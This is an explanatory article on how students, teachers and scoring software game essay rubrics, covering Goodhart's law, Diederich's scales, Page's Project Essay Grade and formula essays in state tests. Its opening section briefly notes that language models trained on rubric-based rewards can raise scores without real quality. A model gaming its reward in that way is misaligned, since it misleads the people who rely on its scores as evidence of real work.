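# Gaming of analytic scoring rubrics in education and automated essay scoring

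## Rubrics, proxies and what counts as gaming a score

An analytic rubric is a guide for scoring work on several named criteria and combining the ratings. Teachers use rubrics to grade essays, and testing organizations use them to train scorers for large examinations. Automated essay scoring uses software instead, usually to predict the score a human reader would give. In both cases, the score is a proxy for something nobody can observe directly, such as skill in written argument. Gaming means raising the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Students can do this by using memorized phrases, teachers by teaching essay formulas, and language models when developers train them on rewards computed from rubrics.

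### Analytic and holistic scoring

The rubric below is invented, but its criteria resemble the content, organization, evidence and language rows in Duke Kunshan University's *Teaching and Learning with Rubrics*. A rater scores each criterion from 0 to 5. The table describes levels 1, 3 and 5, and the rater gives a 2 or 4 to essays that fall between those levels and a 0 to essays below level 1.

| Criterion | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
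|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | States a position with almost no argument for it | Gives reasons for the position but ignores obvious objections | Builds the position from reasons and answers the strongest objection |
| Evidence | Offers bare assertion or irrelevant examples | Offers relevant examples, loosely tied to the claims | Offers accurate examples and explains how each bears on its claim |
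| Organization | Paragraphs follow no clear order | Has an introduction, body and conclusion, with abrupt turns | Each paragraph follows from the one before |
| Language | Errors often hide the meaning | Errors are noticeable but the meaning is clear | Wording is precise and almost free of error |

The total is a weighted sum. If r is the rating on a criterion and w is that criterion's weight, then

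S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄.

With every weight at 1, the highest possible total is 20. Syracuse University's *Analytic Rubrics* describes this procedure and allows unequal weights when some criteria matter more. The makers of IELTS, an English test widely used for university admission, weight four criteria equally and average the scores. A high score on one criterion can therefore offset a low score on another, and a writer who knows the weights can work out where gaining a point takes the least effort.

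Some test makers limit how far good grammar and spelling can make up for weak ideas. Texas rates essays in its state reading tests from 0 to 3 for ideas and from 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar and spelling, so ideas carry three-fifths of the points. But an essay that gets 0 for ideas also gets 0 for conventions, however correct its sentences are, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024).

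Holistic scoring gives a piece of work one score for the general impression it makes. ETS, the Educational Testing Service, uses it for the essay in the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. Raters judge the essay's overall quality on a six-point scale, and the test taker receives a single score for writing. An analytic rubric takes longer to apply but shows students which part of their work to improve. It also assumes that writing has separable subskills, which not everyone accepts. Vanguri's *What Scoring Rubrics Teach Students (and Teachers) About Style*, a study of rubrics from composition courses, reports the writing scholar Edward White's view that there is no agreement about which separable subskills exist, if any do. If White is right, the separate ratings on an analytic rubric may all record the same general impression.

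### Why a good proxy stops working

A construct is the ability or quality that test makers want to measure. A proxy is a measurable feature that they use in its place, such as essay length in place of developed ideas. Scoring software depends on proxies. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, explained that the scoring engines of the time worked only with variables they could extract from a text and combine mathematically. They could check spelling or subject-verb agreement but could not directly assess argument, critical thinking or the truth of a claim. Human readers can assess these, but they too may give credit for length or rare words when they read quickly.

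Length is a reasonable proxy for quality in ordinary essays, because a student with more ideas usually needs more sentences to set them out. That holds as long as students write more because they have more to express. Once they learn that length earns points, some will repeat themselves, and length will then reflect willingness to pad as well as the supply of ideas. The original correlation was real. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the problem arises with genuine regularities that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

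The best-known name for this problem, Goodhart's law, comes from a remark the British economist Charles Goodhart made at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to guide policy by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and the relationship then broke down, especially for the measures they had chosen. Goodhart originally said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it "for control purposes". His own account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The version most people now quote, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audits of British universities.

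Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s, applies more directly to schooling because it covers damage to the activity being measured as well as to the measure. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law predicts that essay scores will lose their meaning, while Campbell's law predicts that the teaching of writing may also get worse.

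Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, took the breakdown apart into separate mechanisms. Some of the gap between score and quality appears with no gaming at all. Suppose a score M equals true quality G plus random error:

M = G + error.

The essays with the highest scores will then tend to be both good and lucky, and their scores will overstate their quality. Strong pressure can also push writing outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy. A relationship observed among essays of 200 to 500 words may fail at 2,000. Someone gaming the score finds another factor that affects it, one that was constant or unnoticed when the test maker adopted the measure, and deliberately changes that factor, as when a writer pads an essay. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of gaming a cobra effect, after a story, perhaps untrue, that people in colonial India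 bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

### Three routes to an undeserved score

A writer can satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose, for example by citing three irrelevant sources when a rubric requires three sources. Test makers try to write descriptions that are harder to exploit in this way. In IELTS's *Writing Band Descriptors* (2023), an essay reaches band 9 for cohesion, the top level, only if its linking "very rarely attracts attention", while linking that is "faulty or mechanical" belongs at band 6. A candidate who starts every paragraph with "moreover" should therefore not score highly. Examiners cannot apply such descriptions by counting features, so they have to use their judgment.

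Raters can misjudge whether an essay meets a criterion, even when the criterion is well written. When IELTS (2023) surveyed 436 of its examiners, only 37 percent felt confident applying band 9 for task response, which covers how well an essay answers the question, and 44 percent felt confident applying band 8. For most other bands, 64 to 84 percent did. Many struggled to tell a "fully developed" position from a "well-developed" one. Low confidence doesn't prove that examiners made errors, and the test's owners have since revised the wording, but a writer who can imitate development has the best chance of getting credit for it where examiners are least sure what it looks like. Zhang's list of common rater errors includes the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one characteristic affects their judgment of the whole essay. Fluent sentences can therefore raise the rating for reasoning.

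A total score can also mislead when every rating is correct, because the rubric omits something that matters. Of 120 rubrics that Vanguri collected from American composition teachers, only 23 contained the word "style", though Vanguri warned that many of the others may cover it under different names. When a rubric does omit a quality, writers lose no points by neglecting it, and working on it leaves them less time for the criteria that earn points. Giving a criterion too little weight has a similar but weaker effect.

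The weights in a rubric can by themselves make a score differ from a reader's verdict. In an invented example, a student starts at 2 on each criterion of the rubric above and has four hours to prepare. Learning a formula for introductions, transitions and stock phrases in that time would add 2 points each to organization and language, while practicing reasoning would add 1 point to reasoning.

| | Reasoning | Evidence | Organization | Language | Total |
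|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After four hours on the formula | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| After four hours on reasoning | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The formula yields one point an hour and practice in reasoning yields a quarter of a point, so a student who wants marks will choose the formula. A reader who cares mainly about reasoning might give it 70 percent of the weight and each other criterion 10 percent. On a 0-to-5 scale, that reader would give the formula essay 2.4 and the better-reasoned essay 2.7, reversing their order. If the remaining weight is split evenly, the order reverses only when reasoning gets more than four-sevenths of the total.

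### Where preparation ends

Whether those four hours on the formula were gaming depends on what the student learned in them. If the student can now arrange material so that a reader follows it, the ratings of 4 are accurate, and any complaint is about the weights. If the student learned only where to insert "in conclusion", the rating for organization is too high. Testing specialists call the second case a construct-irrelevant response strategy, a way of answering that raises the score without showing more of the construct. The term appears in the title of Bejar, Flor and colleagues' *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (2014), and Higgins and Heilman's *Managing What We Can Measure* (2014) also treats gaming as construct-irrelevant behavior. The term is useful because it leaves out motive, so it covers even a student whose teacher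 presented the formula as good writing and who has deceived nobody.

A workable test for gaming is whether the score gain would survive a change of task and reader. Practice in planning paragraphs should also help with a report for an employer, but memorizing a paragraph with gaps for the topic words will not. The IELTS rules fit this distinction at the extremes, though most of what coaching schools sell falls in between. The makers of IELTS publish videos that explain each criterion and invite candidates to prepare with them, and they reserve band 0 for a few cases, including when there is proof that a candidate memorized the whole answer.

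People still dispute what counts as gaming a score, partly because they disagree about what the test should measure. Knowing a language includes knowing set phrases, so a language test can hardly treat every learned phrase as a trick. One teacher may see a fixed essay plan as a support for beginners, while another sees it as a substitute for thinking. The disagreement is sharper when money depends on scores. In an experiment in Texarkana around 1970, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal. Few people accepted this defense, but it remained an open question whether contractors could fairly drill pupils on similar items from other tests. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a milder case, in which a teacher trains general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests then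 correlate less well than before, but the pupils are not necessarily worse off.

### Agreement between scorers

Test makers usually defend a scoring method by showing that two people, or a person and a machine, give the same essays similar scores. Exact agreement is the share of essays on which the two scores match. Adjacent agreement is the share on which they differ by one point, though many reports count exact matches too. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether essays that one scorer rates higher also get higher scores from the other. It is unaffected if one scorer is harsher by the same amount on every essay.

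Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements heavily. The calculation begins with the average squared difference between the two scores, D. It then needs D_chance, the average squared difference that would arise if each scorer kept the same spread of scores but matched them to essays at random. The statistic is

κ = 1 − D / D_chance.

Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It squares the difference between the two scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

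These measures can give very different results for the same set of scores. Suppose a human gives equal numbers of essays 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a machine always gives one point more. Exact agreement is zero, every score is within one point, the correlation is a perfect 1, and kappa is about .71. That kappa would be high enough for many testing programs. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) report in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that programs commonly accept a kappa or correlation of .70, on the reasoning that the machine then accounts for roughly half the variance in scores. Programs also check that the machine's average is within .15 standard deviations of the human average, and this machine would fail that check by a wide margin. But a machine can do well on both checks and still predict poorly. Casabianca and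 colleagues describe a test item with a kappa of .86 and almost no difference in averages. On that item, the machine's scores removed only a quarter of the error in predicting a response's "true" score, meaning the average it would get from a great many human raters.

Agreement statistics describe only the essays in the sample, and few of those may be gamed. Suppose 1 essay in 100 is gamed, and the machine overrates each gamed essay by 3 points but matches the human score on the rest. Exact agreement is then 99 percent, and if scores have a standard deviation of about one point, kappa stays above .95. The sample may also predate the gaming, since students have little reason to write for a machine before it grades them. A trick that works on both the human and the machine won't show up as disagreement. Engines are trained on human scores, as Zhang noted, and can reproduce the raters' biases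 as well as their good judgment.

Supporters of automated scoring first defended it by showing how closely it reproduced human scores. Perelman argued in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that this evidence had proved insufficient. More recently, Walsh and Ivan (2026) observe in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* that automated systems commonly match or beat trained raters on agreement, yet researchers have often shown them to be vulnerable to features unrelated to the construct. As a partial safeguard, Texas checks a random sample of answers and also sends answers to human raters when the engine's confidence in its score is low. The confidence check catches essays the engine flags as difficult to score, but an essay written to fit the engine's proxies may get a high score with high confidence.

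## The first analytic scales and the first computer grader, 1961 to 1983

The analytic scales that many teachers came to use grew out of a study of how much readers disagree, and why, when they judge student writing at the point of college admission. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, published by ETS, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade the same 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. They worked without a common standard because the researchers wanted to see the differences of opinion that appear in "uncontrolled grading".

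The 53 readers could choose among nine grades. Ninety-four percent of the papers received at least seven different grades, and every paper received at least five. The number of readers partly explains this spread, since a single unusual reader can add a grade to a paper's list. But the median correlation between two readers was only .31, so a typical pair shared about a tenth of the variance in their grades. Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variability in grades to random error or the preferences of individual readers. In the remainder they found a substantial core of agreement about general merit and some systematic differences in standards.

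### From comments to criteria

To explain those differences, the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlations. The 53 readers made 1,378 pairs, and each pair had its own correlation. Readers who tend to favor the same papers correlate more highly with one another than with everyone else, so the method groups them on one factor. The analysis produced five factors, which the researchers called "schools of thought".

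The grades showed which readers agreed with each other but not why, so the researchers sorted the readers' comments into 55 categories under seven topics. The table gives their names for the five factors and some of the comments that went with each, as Vanguri lists them.

| Factor | Some of the comments associated with it |
|---|---|
| Ideas | relevance, clarity, development, persuasiveness |
| Form | organization, coherence, analysis, spelling |
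| Flavor | style, originality, interest, sincerity |
| Mechanics | punctuation, grammar, sentence structure |
| Wording | word choice, logic, clichés, jargon |

Spelling seems out of place under Form, and logic under Wording. The groups reflect which remarks went together among these readers, and someone working from a theory of good writing would probably have arranged them differently. The researchers conceded that the readers might not accept the names. The schools of readers did not follow occupations either, except that the three readers closest to Flavor were all writers or editors. The report described the ideas this group valued as ones "that will sell an article rather than ideas that will pass an examination".

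Diederich later built an analytic scale from this work and published it in 1966. Teachers rated a paper from one to five on each of eight criteria, including ideas, organization and flavor, then weighted the ratings and added them up. Researchers used the scale for more than two decades, according to *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014), a review of his collected writings. Diederich meant it to give teachers a "common vocabulary" in place of the "blur" of general impressions. Two teachers who disagreed about a paper could use the scale to find out whether they disagreed about its organization or its spelling.

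The scale therefore addressed the disagreement among readers. It did not establish that the criteria captured good writing, because they came from what one group of readers had happened to notice and reward. Telling readers to look for the same things makes them agree more closely, whether or not those things are worth looking for. The 1961 report said that objective tests could measure Mechanics and Wording well enough for practical purposes, but that there was "no way at present" to measure Ideas, Form or Flavor reliably, even with essays.

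Later critics thought this work was reductive. The writing scholar Bob Broad, who dates the birth of modern writing assessment to the 1961 study, charged that it "set out to simplify and standardize" the judgment of writing. Haswell had once made a similar complaint but came to think it was unfair to Diederich, who despised course grades and once drafted a student profile with 97 items. Haswell argued that Diederich wanted the scale to help teachers settle their differences, and that other people turned it into a way to pass and fail papers. This is a fair defense of Diederich but a weaker one of his scale, because the scale produced a total score that was easy to use as a grade.

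Students writing for the readers of 1961 had little idea what to aim for, since a paper that pleased one reader might easily displease the next. Once readers shared criteria for awarding points, grades became fairer and easier to prepare for.

### Project Essay Grade

Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut, a former high school English teacher, wanted to reduce the work of grading. A single high school assignment could bring in 150 papers, and he remembered spending long weekends grading them. In December 1964 he began Project Essay Grade, the first automated essay scoring program, with early money from the College Board, which was then paying people to grade hundreds of thousands of essays a year. He published the first results in 1966.

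Page coined the words "trin" and "prox" to describe the project's central difficulty. A trin is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, and a prox is something a computer can measure that approximates the trin or at least correlates with it. The terms correspond to construct and proxy. Page used diction as an example of a trin. A computer of the 1960s could not determine whether a word was apt in its context, but Page reasoned that students with better diction would probably use less common words. A computer could check each word in an essay against a stored list of common words, and the proportion missing from the list would be a prox for diction.

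Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) describes the procedure in the most detail. The researchers started with 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12 of an American high school. At least four teachers independently judged the overall quality of each essay. The researchers then guessed which measurable features might correlate with those judgments and wrote programs to count them. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and an IBM 7040 computer processed them sentence by sentence and totaled the counts for each essay.

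The last step was multiple regression, which finds the weighted sum of the features that best predicts the human grade:

predicted grade = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₀x₃₀.

Each x is one of the 30 proxes and each b is its weight. Regression finds the weights that minimize the squared differences between predicted and human grades. If essays with more commas had received higher grades, and no other feature accounted for this, commas received a positive weight without anyone having to decide that they were good.

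Some of Page's results are below. The weights are standardized, which makes them comparable across features that have different units.

| Feature | Correlation with teachers' grades | Weight in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | .53 | .30 |
| Average word length | .51 | .12 |
| Words on the common-word list | −.48 | −.07 |
| Number of commas | .34 | .09 |
| Length of essay in words | .32 | .32 |
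| Spelling errors | −.21 | −.13 |
| Number of paragraphs | .06 | −.11 |

Essays with many common words tended to get lower grades, but this prox for diction received a small weight because common words are mostly short, so it overlapped with word length. Essay length received the largest weight. If all the other counts were the same, an essay one standard deviation longer, on the scale Page used, would get a predicted grade about a third of a standard deviation higher.

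The predicted grades correlated .71 with the teachers' combined judgment, so the 30 counts accounted for about half the variance. By May 1967 a revised program had reached .77. A formula with 30 weights will always fit some chance features of the essays used to derive it, so Page also ran a stricter test. He used weights from one set of 138 essays to grade 138 essays by other students. He then printed the correlations among five judges, four teachers and the computer, under the heading "Which One is the Computer?"

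The computer was Judge C, as Page revealed in his chapter of *Automated Essay Scoring* (2003), edited by Shermis and Burstein. Its correlations with the four teachers ran from .48 to .53 and averaged .50, while the teachers' correlations with one another ran from .44 to .61 and averaged .55. Page called the five judges indistinguishable for practical purposes, though the teachers agreed slightly better with one another than with the computer. The teachers' agreement was also a low standard, since two sets of grades that correlate at .55 share less than a third of their variance.

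### Grading creativity by counting commas

Critics told Page that a machine might be able to judge mechanics but would fail to judge originality. To test this, he chose five traits, partly borrowed from Diederich: ideas, organization, style, mechanics and creativity. In 1966 a group of 32 English teachers rated 256 essays on all five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. Page then used the same 30 counts to predict each trait.

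After corrections for chance and for inconsistency among the teachers, the correlations were .78 for creativity and for ideas, .77 for style, .69 for mechanics and .64 for organization. By this measure the program did better on creativity than on mechanics. Page attributed the supposed difficulty of grading creativity to the human judges, who agreed on it less than on the other traits.

The program may instead have been predicting a halo effect in the teachers' ratings, since none of the 30 counts has any obvious connection with originality. Page lent this some support in 2003, when he wrote that ratings on separate traits tend to correlate highly and that many judges give much the same overall opinion under each heading. In the 1966 ratings, the teachers did rank some essays differently on different traits. But predicting the creativity rating well is weak evidence that the program had found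 a prox for creativity itself.

Page distinguished between simulating a human rating, without much concern for how the human arrived at it, and analyzing the essay deeply. He placed his results in the first category and acknowledged that his programs "largely ignored order and sequence". Shuffling the words within each sentence would not have changed an essay's length, word lengths or number of commas. He sketched a future grader that would parse sentences, work out what each pronoun referred to and compare a student's statements with those in a model answer, but its most important parts were far beyond the software of the time.

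### Supplying the prox without the trin

Page's prox for diction has the same weakness as essay length. A student who learns that rare words earn points can memorize some and put them in anywhere, which raises the prox while the trin stays the same or gets worse. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares this to a house with a large library, whose owner is probably well read, although anyone can buy books by the foot. Perelman aims the comparison at e-rater, a later ETS program that also adds up weighted proxies, but it applies equally to Page's design.

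Page answered objections of this sort in the 2003 chapter. His models by then used 30 to 40 variables, and he wrote that it would be hard to coach a writer on all of them at once, and that a student who had mastered them all would quite likely be a good writer. The second claim is plausible, but the difficulty of coaching offers less protection against gaming than it seems to, because a student can get a higher grade without mastering every variable. In the 1967 formula, length and variation in word length had by far the largest weights, and a coach could in an afternoon teach a student to pad an essay with a few long words.

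Page was more cautious about students who write in bad faith. He acknowledged that his recent research had used only sincere essays by people who wanted good scores. One of his routines looked for vulgar words, and he expected other routines could pick out bizarre essays for a human to read. But he said nobody had shown that the program could do this comprehensively. He also noted that most high-stakes uses kept at least one human reader.

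Page answered critics who said the computer counted the wrong things by comparing it to human judges. Testing organizations decide which judges to invite back by how well their grades correlate with those of other judges, and Page asked why a computer should face a different test. The comparison is fair for ordinary essays, but agreement statistics are weak evidence of how well a computer grades padded ones.

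The human grades that Page's program imitated were an uncertain guide to good writing. In his foreword to the same book, the education researcher Carl Bereiter recalled work from the 1980s in which Sarah Friedman mixed essays by professional writers with student essays. Human raters did not give the professionals particularly high marks.

Few students had any reason to game Project Essay Grade in its first two decades. Schools had no practical way to get essays into a computer, and Page wrote that the project went into "sleep mode" during the 1970s and early 1980s. Haswell, in *Automatons and Automated Scoring*, recounts that writing teachers dismissed the work at once as misguided and trivial, then mostly ignored the subject until commercial scoring programs arrived. One exception was Arthur Daigon, who predicted in 1966 that computers would first be used to grade large tests of writing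 proficiency whose papers are never returned to the writers.

### The adverbs at Brooklyn College

Meanwhile, students were learning to write for human scorers. The City University of New York used a writing test to place its students. In 1983 Kenneth Bruffee reported in *Notes from the National Testing Network in Writing*, the university's newsletter on writing assessment, that during one testing period readers at Brooklyn College had found a whole batch of papers that used the same connecting adverbs ("however", "accordingly", "therefore") in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. Bruffee wrote that the students had "attempted" coherence this way, which suggests that the readers did not think they had achieved it.

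Perelman, who quotes the report, believes the readers immediately recognized test preparation, and adds that a scoring program would have missed the coaching and rewarded it. Page's figures only weakly support the claim that a program would have rewarded it, at least for his early program. Teachers gave somewhat higher grades to essays with more connective words, with a correlation of .18, but the weight for connectives in the full formula was −.02. The adverbs could have raised a score only through extra length, longer words or the commas around them.

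Perelman has a stronger case when he says that a program would have missed the coaching. Page's program graded each essay separately, and the coaching at Brooklyn College showed in how closely the papers resembled each other. A human reader who saw only one paper might have found it stiff without guessing that other students had learned the same three words.

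## Formula essays in state tests and the SAT, 1990s to 2016

In the 1990s, coaching like that at Brooklyn College became ordinary classroom teaching, as American states tested writing and gave teachers the scoring guides. Some states had begun in the 1980s to judge writing from student essays instead of multiple-choice questions. Hillocks (2003), in *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing*, counted writing assessments in 48 of the 50 states. Teachers could study the criteria along with sample papers for each score, and those at schools under pressure to raise results had good reason to use the scoring guide as a lesson plan.

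### From criterion to classroom formula

Teachers often taught the five-paragraph essay, which states a position and three points in the first paragraph, develops each point in its own paragraph, and repeats the position in the last. The Illinois State Board of Education's *ISAT Writing Rubric* (2006) for eighth-grade persuasive essays shows how well this formula could fit a state's criteria. Scorers rated focus, support, organization and integration (how well the essay worked as a whole) from 1 to 6, and conventions such as spelling from 1 to 3. The table compares some requirements for a score of 4 with the parts of the formula.

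| Feature | Some of what earned a 4 | Matching part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | A general opening or a preview of the points, and a closing that may simply restate the introduction | A first paragraph that lists three points and a last one that repeats them |
| Support | Specific detail for most points, not necessarily even or deep | A reason and an example in each middle paragraph |
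| Organization | Separate paragraphs for most major points, with appropriate transitions | One paragraph for each point, opening with a phrase such as "another reason" |
| Integration | A simple, clear essay of limited depth | The whole plan, competently filled in |

The state counted integration twice, according to the Illinois State Board of Education (2008):

total = focus + support + organization + conventions + 2 × integration.

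Totals ran from 6 to 33. A student with 4s on the six-point features, one of which counted double, and full marks for conventions got 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 8 = 23. A weak writer with 2s throughout got 12 and could nearly double that score by learning the formula. A 6 for support required extensive development through explanation, evidence and examples. Although the rubric reserved its top marks for better writing, a teacher with many weak writers could gain more points by bringing them up to 4s than by teaching for the top marks.

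The rubric also made it risky to depart from the plan. An essay that developed more or fewer points than it previewed matched the description of a 3 for focus. A student who thought of a fourth reason while writing had to revise the opening or leave the reason out. Younger students could score higher with the formula. In third grade, the Illinois State Board of Education's *ISAT Writing Rubric* (2006) allowed a 6 for focus to an essay that previewed its points, addressed each one and restated them at the end.

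Illinois officials denied that the test was formulaic. In the Illinois State Board of Education's *ISAT Writing Frequently Asked Questions* (2008), they told teachers that students did not need five paragraphs or a preview, and that on rare occasions a single paragraph could meet every requirement. They also called it unethical to put up posters that guided students step by step through the test. They described the rubric accurately, but a rubric can reward a formula without requiring it. Teachers also had practical reasons to choose the formula. Newfields mentions in *Book Review* (2006) that an American writing teacher might see 130 students a day, and that formulaic essays are much easier to grade.

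Sample papers then showed teachers how good the writing had to be to meet a criterion in practice. The Texas guide devoted the most space to "elaboration", which it defined as developing ideas clearly, logically and completely. One question asked whether teenagers should have to do a year of unpaid community service after high school. The guide's example of a "fully elaborated" reason was a paragraph by a student who objected that service would interfere with college and work. The student mentioned having to pay $350 a month for a Nissan 280 ZX and its insurance, and added that other people helped their parents with rent.

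Hillocks separated the paragraph into claims, evidence and warrants, which are the general rules that connect evidence to a claim. Only one of the five supporting claims came with evidence, the car payments. A top-scoring essay on the same question contradicted itself. Its writer argued that a three-month summer was too short for students to forget much, then cited personal experience of how easily they forget material over the summer. The official commentary praised the essay's "convincing evidence".

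This was a demanding way to read essays by students who had received no facts about the issue, but Hillocks also objected to the lack of facts. Testing directors in Illinois, Oregon and Texas told him that they could not hold students responsible for specific knowledge, so scorers had to accept assertions where an argument needed evidence. Teachers in Texas told the researchers that elaboration mattered most for passing. One supervisor admitted to walking around the room during the test and encouraging students to write more, which the state prohibited.

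### Teaching in five states

The evaluation researcher Linda Mabry had described the general problem a few years earlier in *Writing to the Rubric* (1999). She argued that standardizing writing tests makes scores more reliable and easier to compare, but that standardized writing is not good writing because good writing demands individual expression. In her account, rubrics were designed for scorers but also became "agents of control" over what schools valued and taught. In *The Trouble with Rubrics*, Kohn quotes her explanation that scorers agree more easily about spelling and organization, and concludes that classrooms using rubrics will favor those qualities. He also reports research she cited in which following the rubric tended to raise scores but produced "vacuous" writing.

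Mabry's point about agreement fits what Diederich and his colleagues concluded in 1961, that tests could measure mechanics reliably but not ideas. Her premise about individual expression is easier to dispute, because a state may reasonably want to know whether a 13-year-old can write a clear letter, even an unoriginal one.

Hillocks studied how the tests affected teaching in five states with different kinds of assessment: Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas. In each state, his team interviewed more than 60 teachers and more than 20 administrators or supervisors from two urban, two suburban, one small-town and one rural district. The team also examined teaching materials, state documents and sample papers. The table shows four of the states.

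| State | How students wrote for the test | Interviewees who taught a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 40 minutes, with no information supplied | 72% |
| Texas | Up to a school day, with no information supplied | nearly 55% |
| Kentucky | A portfolio on topics they chose, over a year or more | 6% |
| New York | Four essays in 11th grade, three of them about supplied texts | 5% |

The formula was mainly the five-paragraph essay. A principal in one district described discussions about preparing kindergartners for it by teaching them to say they had three reasons for something. A third-grade teacher there used "first, next, last" to get three middle paragraphs from students and told the interviewer, "we pound it, pound it, pound it!"

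The stakes for schools do not fully explain these figures. Hillocks described the stakes as high in Texas and low in Illinois, yet formula teaching was more common in Illinois. The design of the test seems to have mattered at least as much. Students who have 40 minutes and no information can use a fixed plan to start writing at once, but the plan is less useful to students who can revise a portfolio. Hillocks (2006), in *Research in Writing, Secondary School, 1984-2003*, reported a similar pattern for revision. It was an important part of teaching for 81 percent of the teachers in Kentucky and 84 percent in Oregon, where the test took three days, but for an average of 46 percent in the other three states.

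Newfields complained that Hillocks's book reported percentages without sample sizes and gave too little information about its methods. The later figure of 60 teachers per state partly resolves this, and with samples of that size, the difference between 5 and 72 percent is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Hillocks did not observe classes, and states that chose portfolios may already have had teachers who disliked formulas.

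Some schools with little reason to worry about test scores also taught the formula. Hillocks describes a study by Elizabeth Kahn of tenth-grade English in a suburban school with above-average state scores. The course's two-week writing unit covered the five-paragraph essay, and the final exam asked students to choose where the thesis belonged in the last paragraph. The correct answer was the first sentence. In another study he reviewed, a promising new teacher adopted the formula because of her mentors and colleagues as well as pressure over the state exam. Testing probably spread and reinforced a habit that schools already had.

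### More writing, much of it short

The tests also got students to write more. When Arthur Applebee studied American high schools in 1979 and 1980, teachers typically spent just over three minutes introducing a writing assignment, and most of what students wrote was shorter than a paragraph. Nearly all of the teachers Hillocks interviewed two decades later talked about compositions of several paragraphs, and some spent several classes preparing students to write one. In Texas, 61 percent of the teachers interviewed thought the state test supported a desirable writing program, and 24 percent disagreed. Hillocks suspected that the teachers had adopted the state's standards as their own, since few had advanced training in writing.

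Applebee returned to the subject with Judith Langer in the four-year National Study of Writing Instruction, published in 2011. Their team visited 260 classrooms in 20 middle and high schools across five states. They interviewed 220 teachers and administrators and surveyed 1,520 randomly selected teachers nationwide. They collected 8,542 English, mathematics, science and social studies assignments from 138 students. Only 19 percent of the assignments called for a paragraph or more. The rest involved writing short answers, filling in blanks or copying information.

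The researchers had picked the 20 schools for their reputations in teaching writing, so the share was probably lower elsewhere. The share also overstates how much writing went beyond a formula, because five-paragraph essays counted as extended writing. Even so, class time spent on extended writing had roughly doubled since 1980, from 3.8 to 7.7 percent.

Teachers reported shaping their lessons around what the exams rewarded. Fifty-five percent of English teachers gave frequent practice in timed writing. But students' own writing, including single sentences, made up only 18 percent of the grade on high-stakes English tests in middle school and 30 percent in high school, so schools had little reason to teach essays for many of these tests. One science teacher told students to use bullet points because nobody graded their sentences. Where exams required explanation, teachers asked for more of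 it. The head of a high school mathematics department, who had once asked only for answers, now expected students to justify them and credited the Advanced Placement exam with much of the change.

This evidence describes what teachers assigned and taught, so it cannot show whether learning the formula made students worse writers than they would otherwise have been. Hillocks thought that students in Texas and Illinois were learning to treat all opinions as equally sound, but he inferred this from the tests, sample papers and interviews.

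He also reported on a program near Chicago in which ninth graders spent five or six weeks learning to argue from evidence. By the end of the year, their scores on tests that supplied crime figures and testimony had risen by more than 1.2 standard deviations. This is a very large gain, but Hillocks had written the scoring guide, which credited the same elements of argument the students had studied. The results show that students can learn to use evidence when a test supplies it, but not how the formula would have affected the same students.

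### The case for a formula

Beginners have to find something to say, put it in order and write correct sentences at the same time. A fixed plan settles the order and leaves them more attention for the rest. Defenders of formulas could also argue that a student who can write five organized paragraphs is better off than one who cannot organize any. When critics warned that the new SAT essay would spread the five-paragraph form, Chiara Coletti of the College Board, which owns the test, told Education Week (2005) that teaching structured writing "can be true instruction".

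In 1991, the writing teacher Thomas Nunnally criticized the formula but valued it for teaching solid principles of composition. He wanted students to ask what ideas could support their thesis, instead of what three ideas could. That question lets the argument determine the number of paragraphs. It also suggests that the formula has become a limit when a student discards a good fourth reason or invents a weak third one. The five-state interviews offer little sign that teachers planned to phase the formula out, and the Illinois rubric rewarded older students only modestly for outgrowing it.

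### Two or three minutes an essay

The SAT, a college admission test, gained a 25-minute essay in March 2005. Two readers each gave it a holistic score from 1 to 6, and the College Board added the two scores. If the readers differed by more than one point, an expert decided the score. Winerip (2005) reported in *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* that readers were told to read each essay once and spend two to three minutes on it. In the Los Angeles Times' *How I Gamed the SAT*, a former scorer described similar instructions to read quickly, not stop to analyze, and accept claims with no basis in fact.

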